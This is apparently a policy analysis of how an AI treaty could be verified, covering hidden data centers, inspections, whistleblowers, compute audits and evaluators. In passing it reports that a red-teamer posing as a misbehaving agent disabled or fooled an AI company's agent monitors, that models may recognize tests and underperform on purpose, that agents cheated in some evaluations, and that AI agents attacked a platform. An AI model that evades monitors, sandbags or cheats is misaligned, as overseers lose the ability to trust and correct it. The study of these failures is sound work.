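| H100s at the site | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 290 days |
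| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with air conditioning | 290 days | 790 years |

Four of the eight proposals name a compute threshold above which training would be illegal. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and the strictest at 10^24. To break a 10^27 limit quickly, a violator would need something like 100,000 chips, and satellites have a good chance of finding a site that big. But a thousand chips could exceed a 10^24 limit in a month, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small.

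The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one program that classifies satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four of the smaller ones. The test doesn't show how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. But the figure applies only if nobody is hiding the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a search could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

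Chips' performance per watt is also growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, computing power that needs 10 MW now would need only about 2.4 MW after three years (10 / 1.6^3), well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

Infrared images can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but so do many factories. Electricity records can show a load that hardly changes between day and night, which is typical of data centers but also of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known crypto mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and a cheating government could falsify the records or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce about 130 MW, enough to run 100,000 H100s.

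Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent methods, so a site that escapes one may still show up in the other. This seems right for a data center in an ordinary warehouse, but an underground site with its own generator could escape both. Sensors can pick up vibrations from its cooling equipment only if someone has already put them nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site but not for searching a whole country.

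Supplier records may be more useful, because a data center also needs switches, transformers and cooling equipment. A company that buys 1,000 network switches but declares no data center would need to explain the purchase. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and suspicious hiring too.

### How hard would it be to keep a large site secret?

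One could argue that the search is easier than these physical signs suggest, because a secret data center needs supplies, repairs and many people. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined this for a seabed site with 100,000 H100s.

Once such a site was running, it could be very hard to detect. At a depth of about 35 meters, currents would usually spread the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the site's sound, which normally means inside the country's territorial waters. Even then, it would record a hum at 100 or 120 hertz, much like that of a wind farm or pumping station.

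Building the site would be far more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables the site would need. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Not every interruption requires a technician, but many common repairs do, such as reseating a network connector or cleaning a fiber.

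Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a better hiding place. I think this weakens the logistics argument more than it helps, because technicians can come and go at a warehouse without attracting attention.

People are harder to hide than machines. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret site would also involve builders, guards, suppliers, accountants and the officials who ordered it. If each of N people has an independent chance p of revealing the secret in a given year,

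chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 500 people know about a secret data center and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. A government would choose loyal people, watch them and punish leaks. It would also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a state can run even a very large project in secret for years.

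A violator could also spread the chips over many small sites and link them through the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, tried to prevent this in its draft agreement, and its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains how. The drafters chose a limit of 25 gigabits a second, which is slower than the links inside an AI cluster but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. The limit helps only while training needs fast links, and low-communication training methods are already reducing that need. Baker and colleagues note that small clusters are difficult for satellites and inspectors to find, but that whistleblowers could still expose them. Using many sites also takes more staff, such as guards and electricians, who could become whistleblowers.

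### Making it easier to report a violation

A technician at an undeclared site may not know that it is undeclared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. They would read them in a room with one representative from each side, neither of whom could see the screen. The inspectors would then know that the employee had read the declaration, without the employer learning which parts the employee spent longest on.

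Regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors would make it harder for an employer to cut off contact. Inspectors could also interview employees, who might contradict one another even if they had agreed to lie. A cash reward would encourage reports, including false ones, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes anonymous reporting channels and public statements by national leaders that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even if a superior ordered it.

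These schemes work best at companies the inspectors already know. Inspectors would not know to interview the staff of a secret site, and a government that built one would be unlikely to encourage its staff to contact them. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where AI researchers work, which might reveal that several prominent engineers had disappeared from public view. That is weak evidence by itself, since people also retire or join classified projects unrelated to the agreement.

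### How a challenge inspection might run

Inspectors can't visit every building that might hold a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and the number above 1 MW could be as high as 30,000. At 20 visits a year, checking 1,000 buildings would take 50 years, so a challenge inspection needs to start from evidence pointing to a particular site.

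A party that suspects an undeclared data center would give the inspectorate a location and some evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes search warrants for properties, files and computers, approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. The judge could reject speculative requests, but would have to decide quickly and without alerting the host. An accused state would find it harder to block an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes against it.

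Under the convention's timetable, the host could have five days' warning before the inspectors entered. It could remove different kinds of evidence at very different speeds:

- A one-terabyte model would take 80 seconds to copy over a link of 100 gigabits a second, and operators could erase logs in minutes.
- 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers if each server holds eight. At 400 chips per truck, removing them would take 25 truckloads.
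- Chillers, transformers and heavy power cables could take weeks to dismantle.

Satellites should therefore be watching the building before the host gets any warning. The first inspectors to arrive would guard the exits and check any vehicle large enough to carry a server, as American inspectors did for missiles at Votkinsk.

By then the model may be gone, but the inspectors may not need it. If the agreement requires states to declare every site above a certain size, an undeclared site above that size is a violation, whatever its chips were doing. Inspectors only have to find out whether the building contains more chips than the limit, and managed access suits such a narrow question. The host could switch off the machines and cover anything secret. Inspectors would then compare serial numbers from randomly chosen racks with the registry. The registry might also show which shipment the chips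 came from.

If the host says the building is a military command center and refuses to open some rooms, inspectors could ask to see the power supply and cooling equipment instead. They should check how much power the building can draw, not how much it is drawing that day, because the host may have switched the chips off. A building that can draw only half a megawatt can't run 10,000 H100s. An empty hall with a 10 MW supply would be highly suspicious but wouldn't prove that chips had been there.

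Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone unused because governments are reluctant to request them. To avoid the same reluctance, an AI agreement could give each party a few short-notice visits a year that require no accusation. Governments might use these, and a visit that found nothing would be less embarrassing.

### Passing on a tip without exposing its source

If only a dozen people know about a secret site, the host can infer from the arrival of inspectors that one of them may have talked. An intelligence agency might therefore withhold a tip to protect its source. The accusation-free visits would help, especially if the inspectorate chose some of them at random, because the host couldn't tell which visits had followed a tip.

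The agency could also give inspectors a location without revealing its source, and the inspectors could then look for evidence they were free to show, such as a commercial satellite image or an equipment invoice. But if protecting the source took three months, the agency might expose a cluster of 100,000 chips long after the cluster had finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Information should flow only toward the inspectors, to avoid a repeat of the American eavesdropping operation in Iraq. Baker and colleagues also advise against letting an international agency do its own spying, because this would expose states to a new intelligence threat, whereas national agencies already spy on one another.

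Some tips will be false, as the forged documents about uranium from Niger were. A government could invent a lead to get inspectors into a rival's military laboratory. A violator could also plant evidence about a legitimate building, let inspectors find nothing, and use that failure to discredit the next accusation. Inspectors could require a second source of a different kind before using an accusatory challenge, and keep a record of how often each government's tips had been right. Neither precaution would catch every careful forgery. Requiring a second source would also let some violators escape, so the governments negotiating the agreement would have to weigh the risk of missing violations against the risk of acting on false tips.

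### Does inspection replace intelligence?

Inspection can largely replace intelligence at declared sites, because inspectors can measure things that a spy would struggle to learn and could not safely publish. For undeclared sites, inspectors need leads from intelligence or some other source. Baker and colleagues similarly count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as verification layers in their own right, but treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined violator could get around them.

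Some of this information can be gathered openly. Satellite observation is lawful, and an agreement could give inspectors access to chip registries, suppliers' accounts and electricity records. But a government with a secret site would control many of these records on its own territory and have a strong motive to alter them. Foreign suppliers' records are harder to falsify, but they won't help much with chips a country makes itself. Covert intelligence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the suspected country's cooperation.

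The two also strengthen each other as deterrents. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a violator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the chance of detection is 30%, the loss from getting caught has to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter cheating. If the chance is 60%, 1.7 times is enough. Spies and whistleblowers make it more likely that somebody notices an undeclared site, and a right of inspection makes it more likely that other governments believe them. A treaty that required the United States and China to stop spying on each other's AI programs in return for inspections would therefore be harder to verify than one based on the unstated assumption that the spying would continue.

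## Can inspectors verify limits on research and capability as well as on compute?

A compute threshold limits only one ingredient of AI, and developers need less of it every year to get the same result. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If this continues,

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 6^t

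A model that 10,000 chips could train in about 290 days today would then need far fewer chips for the same 290 days:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same result | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

The power needed would fall even faster, because chips' performance per watt is also growing. Scher and Thiergart cite growth by a factor of 1.6 a year. With that included, a job that needs 10 megawatts now would need about 0.11 megawatts in two years (10 / (36 × 1.6^2)), far too little for a satellite search to pick out.

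A limit of 10^26 FLOP would already have missed some of the strongest models of 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A government therefore can't reliably infer how much compute a rival used from how good the rival's model is.

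Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but this would mean more work for inspectors. Shavit's formula gave 15 inspectors for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold fell sixfold each year and the stock of chips stayed the same, the formula would give about 90 inspectors after one year and 540 after two.

The sixfold figure is an average, and a small hidden cluster might not get the full benefit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites evidence that several of the most important algorithmic innovations bring different gains at small and large scales. If a violator gained only a factor of three a year, the job would need about 1,100 chips after two years instead of 280. The threshold would still become mostly ineffective, but more slowly.

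Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count this computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in the United States, Europe and China largely assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Developers were also doing more reinforcement learning by then, so longer reasoning may explain only part of the acceleration. Even if inspectors could confirm that a site's chips ran only inference, they would not know how much more capable it was making the model.

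A developer might also split one large job into several that each stay below the threshold, or spread it over several sites. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting. Their approach relies on what a cloud company can observe about its customers' work, but a government could divide a job among several companies. Treaty inspectors would then have to combine records from all of them.

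### Restricting the research itself

The compute threshold becomes less effective as researchers find better methods, so an agreement could restrict some of their research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes 28 mechanisms for verifying such restrictions, without settling which research to ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared organizations, five for monitoring declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

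Research can leave very little physical evidence. The paper cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computing in less than four days, and there is no known way to find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a few chips fail at scale.

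Inspectors could look for secret research by reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters. If a secret team discovered a better training method on 50 hidden chips and wanted to use it on 50,000 declared ones, the method would have to appear in that code. An AI reviewer could flag the method as new without showing human inspectors the rest of the code. The team could still use the method on its hidden chips. Inspectors would also need proof that the code they reviewed was the code that ran, and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer into approving it.

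Inspectors could also gather evidence by interviewing researchers. The paper estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but a researcher is unlikely to reveal a secret government project in front of that official.

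Whistleblowers could report violations without waiting for an interview. The paper models their rewards on an American program for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money regulators collect and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

Companies could also submit regular attestations, in which at least five employees from different divisions state that nobody is doing or planning banned research. These take few resources, but according to the paper, they would probably fail against a highly competent adversary.

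The paper rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. At declared organizations, it favors automated review of code and of the work people give AI models, with humans looking only when something seems wrong. It also considers reviewing training runs for new methods especially valuable. These ratings are informal judgments of costs and benefits, not test results. If they are right, a limit on research would depend even more on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering than a limit on chips would.

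Interviews and whistleblowers will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people, but they could monitor only the systems running on chips they knew about.

A ban on frontier research would probably deter many researchers even if inspectors could not catch everyone. The paper estimates that effort on this research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. That estimate depends on governments enforcing the ban, and a government running a secret project would exempt its own researchers.

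Governments could misuse some of the verification mechanisms, such as sting operations, reviews before publication and monitoring software on researchers' computers, to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate work. The paper itself warns of this and describes whistleblower channels as much less open to abuse. It remains uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

### Accounting for how companies use their chips

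An agreement could limit the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable, instead of requiring inspectors to judge each research project. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that delaying training runs is not enough, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and cause a sudden jump in capability when the runs resumed. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers would get six times as much from the same chips after a one-year delay.

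In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how the disclosures would work. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type and user for every job, and link research jobs to their code and data. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the answers were later used in training. AI programs and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they improved capabilities, and convert the hours of different chips into a common unit. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

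The proposal includes an invented example of a company before and after it moves chips away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Customer answers reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly building better successors) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

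Anthropic has started to publish figures of this kind, including its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's securities filing shows an $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Dean and Larsen recommend financial filings for such disclosures because companies face liability for false ones.

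Lifland says auditors have to verify both that the chips they can see did what the company claims and that the company isn't using others they can't see. Counting chips and re-running sampled jobs could help. Dean and Larsen would also have each report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project if 10% of the computing in that category actually went into capabilities, and a 45% chance if only 2% did. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was misclassified.

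Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but no audit has tested this. If they mean 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21% of its compute on capabilities. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days.

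The classification may cause more disputes than the logging. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they have no precise definition. For example, a project that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both safer and better at programming. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no work outside it greatly improves capabilities. But to check this, auditors would have to predict the effects of research, which researchers themselves often can't do.

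A company could also move the work elsewhere. It might rent chips outside the audit or use another company's public model to do the research. In the second case, the other company would record the computing as ordinary customer use, and auditors would need records from both companies to detect the research.

The proposal is for companies in one country, where courts and regulators can punish false reports. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits as early as feasible. But under a treaty, the government that runs the courts might be helping the company cheat, so the 6% estimate may not apply.

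### Evaluators with inside access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes placing outside evaluators inside each frontier AI company, with the same sort of access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models themselves. Amodei calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable.

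Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the law should require them.

An earlier project illustrates what inspectors could find. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher posed as a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the researcher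 almost immediately. An outsider could hardly have learned either fact from published documents.

METR had much less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

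The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was complete. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

Even evaluators with a lot of inside information have been unable to determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

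METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. A treaty could adopt the same rule, but a rival government would have to take the evaluators' word for much of the rest. Cooperative inspection would then lose one of its main advantages, which is that it gives other governments evidence they can examine.

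Payment is another potential problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI output to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, paid for the computing credits. An international inspectorate would need its own budget for such work, though OpenAI's funding doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased.

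### Why test scores are weaker evidence than chip counts

A low score on a capability test is much harder to interpret than a shortfall in a chip count, even though testing seems a more direct way to check what a model can do, which is what governments ultimately care about. If a model fails a test of its ability to do AI research, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. The model may also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, or the developer may have submitted a weakened copy.

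A test therefore gives only a lower bound:

ability shown in the test ≤ ability the model has

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that it is not currently feasible to set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so a low test score can't confirm that a model is under an agreed limit. A high score can show that a model is over the limit, but inspectors would still need to check for cheating, because METR found that AI agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs.

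Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

Pretraining loss is a more exact measure. It shows how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning:

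loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model with a lower loss makes better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Inspectors could calculate the loss in a trusted data center, using text the developer had not seen. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, so a developer could respect the limit and still make the model much more capable afterward.

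*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes using capability tests to decide where to look more closely. If an agreement has frozen both chips and algorithms, models shouldn't get much better, so an unexplained jump in scores would justify examining the developer's code and chip records. These tests work only on models that inspectors can access, which excludes any that a government keeps secret.

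## How would the parts fit into one agreement, and what would follow a violation?

Chip counts, power meters and recomputation each provide one kind of evidence about a data center. An agreement would also have to set the limit, give inspectors the right to enter, and specify what happens after a suspected violation. Four recent proposals combine these parts in different ways, but none has been put into practice.

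### Four designs

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents article by article. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, before they could start. The treaty would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before it. The 10^24 limit is low enough to rule out training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

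Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips there continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

Baker and colleagues offer a six-layer toolkit rather than a treaty: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues focuses on how rivals could check computations without reading each other's secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a hybrid organization that would rely mainly on remote monitoring to verify a treaty with many members.

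| | Draft treaty | Six layers | Oxford report | Hybrid organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Whatever states choose, if a violation takes thousands of chips for months | Training and inference in data centers, under rules that states choose | Left to the treaty's negotiators |
| Who inspects | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | A rival government or a third party | The parties, with a neutral data center | The organization's own staff |
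| Access | Continuous at declared sites; challenge inspections within 24 hours | Devices on or near the chips, and contact with staff | Inspection of hardware, and tests that reveal only results | Power, export and cloud data first, then visits |
| What states must build first | A chip register and space for relocated chips | Little for the staff-based layers; devices and trusted computers for the rest | Monitoring devices and the neutral data center | A monitoring network and an inspectorate |
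| Time needed | 120 days to two years | Staff-based layers soon; no date for the rest | Months for some devices, up to five years for the whole | No estimate |

Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in late 2025. In an Oxford report a few months earlier, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. These judgments are compatible because the treaty lets inspectors shut down whatever they can't check, while Harack and colleagues were looking for verification methods that would let even military data centers keep running without revealing their secrets.

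The case for the draft treaty has weakened since then. Scher and colleagues assumed that inspectors would mainly have to tell training apart from inference, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. METR's later findings about Anthropic's models cast doubt on that assumption. Inspectors might now have to check what finished models are working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

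### What could start at once

States could count chips, install cameras and interview staff without waiting for new technology. They could also switch chips off while inspectors watched, since it is much easier to verify that a machine is off than to verify what it is computing. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters:

| H100s in the cluster | Monitoring begins by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
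|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The running times are 2.5 times shorter than in the earlier tables because Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit number format and 50% utilization. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines closely match the running times. If an operator began a forbidden run on the first day, inspectors would arrive about when it finished or shortly before. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish such a run within hours, so inspectors would have to be on site when the treaty took effect. The two years allowed for the smallest clusters conflict with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to declare and consolidate all of them.

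Large data centers could stay where they are and keep running existing models under supervision. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely. The move might have to wait until new buildings are ready.

More precise monitoring would take longer. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but expect new features inside the chips to take several years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable government, and think retrofitting might take another one to two years. Until then, operators would have to accept inspectors on site or leave their chips idle.

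### Why independent layers help

Suppose three checks each miss 30% of violations. If their failures are independent,

chance that all three miss = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that one trick defeats all three checks in 10% of cases, and that each check independently misses 22% of the remaining violations. Each still misses about 30% overall, but

chance that all three miss = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22^3 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

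This is four times as high. A fourth check with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 10%, so inspectors would gain more from blocking the shared trick. If every failure had the same cause, three checks would miss 30% of violations, the same as one check.

Using an undeclared site would evade taps, meters and cameras all at once, because inspectors would never have installed them there. A small team of loyal, closely watched engineers could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical schemes in parallel, one based on security features in AI chips and the other on new networking equipment, so that a flaw in the chips would leave the second scheme intact. But both schemes rely on the neutral data center, so someone who compromised it could defeat both.

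Combining technical checks with human sources is a better way to avoid shared weaknesses. Baker and colleagues point out that a government would need people's help to sabotage a chip's security features. A change to an existing chip design normally goes through several rounds of approval at the manufacturer, so many employees would know about the change and could report it.

Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of compliant sites, almost 3% of them will set off at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms would cut this to about 0.03%, but inspectors would then miss 22% of violations instead of 2.7%. A sensible compromise might be to ask questions after one alarm and demand extra access after two.

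### Staff and cost

In the early stages, an inspectorate's main expense would be staff. Scher and colleagues mention that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Keeping two at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors, compared with about 100 at the OPCW.

Paying each inspector $130,000, the top of the range for nuclear and chemical inspectors, would cost between $87 million and $345 million a year. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about five times as many staff and cost up to $1.7 billion a year. If everyone on that larger staff earned $500,000, the low end for senior AI engineers, the annual cost could reach $6.6 billion. But inspectors don't need to be frontier researchers to watch cameras and check seals, so the lower salary is more realistic for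 most of them.

Keeping experienced inspectors could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away expertise. Losing expertise would hurt an AI inspectorate more, because it would have to keep revising its procedures as the technology changed.

The equipment could cost more than the staff. According to Baker and colleagues, precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, or about 20 million devices worldwide. Using one for every rack of 72 chips would reduce that to about 280,000, but with larger measurement errors. Replacing chips that have insecure hardware would cost far more, at $120 billion for four million H100s.

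Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would initially pay the whole regular budget, so either could weaken the inspectorate by withholding its share.

### From an alarm to a finding

If the power readings at a declared inference site started to look like training, inspectors would check the meter and compare its readings with other evidence, such as network traffic. If they still suspected training, the draft treaty would let the other government ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an answer.

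If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors need more access. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first check a larger sample of the site's chips, staff or declared work. The parties could then let the compliance tests reveal more than a yes or no and, as a last step, let inspectors read the developer's code. In an extreme case, the operator would have to switch off the suspect cluster during the investigation. This would stop any violation there, but an innocent operator would lose a lot of money.

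The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspected undeclared sites in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision, and until then foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. But the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its rule that inspections go ahead by default.

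Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would avoid the veto, but it depends on good data, and much of the data would come from the host's own power grid or from voluntary reports. Some detection methods would also produce thousands of false alarms. Negotiators would have to agree in advance which combination of readings justified an inspection, a question Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work.

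Inspectors would also have to find out who was responsible, since a company might break the limit without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A government's silence would then suggest that it was complicit. But a government could still help a company cheat and report the violation only when discovery seemed likely.

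The draft treaty leaves the formal finding of a violation to a council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Consensus is a good rule for approving training runs, because neither government can start one without the other's agreement, but it also lets a violator block a decision to stop a run. The accuser would still receive all of the technical body's data and could act on its own conclusions.

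### Breakout time

These steps take time, and a violator may not need much. Breakout time, the measure used for Iran's uranium, would here run from a detectable breach to a finished model. The other parties can stop a violation only if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

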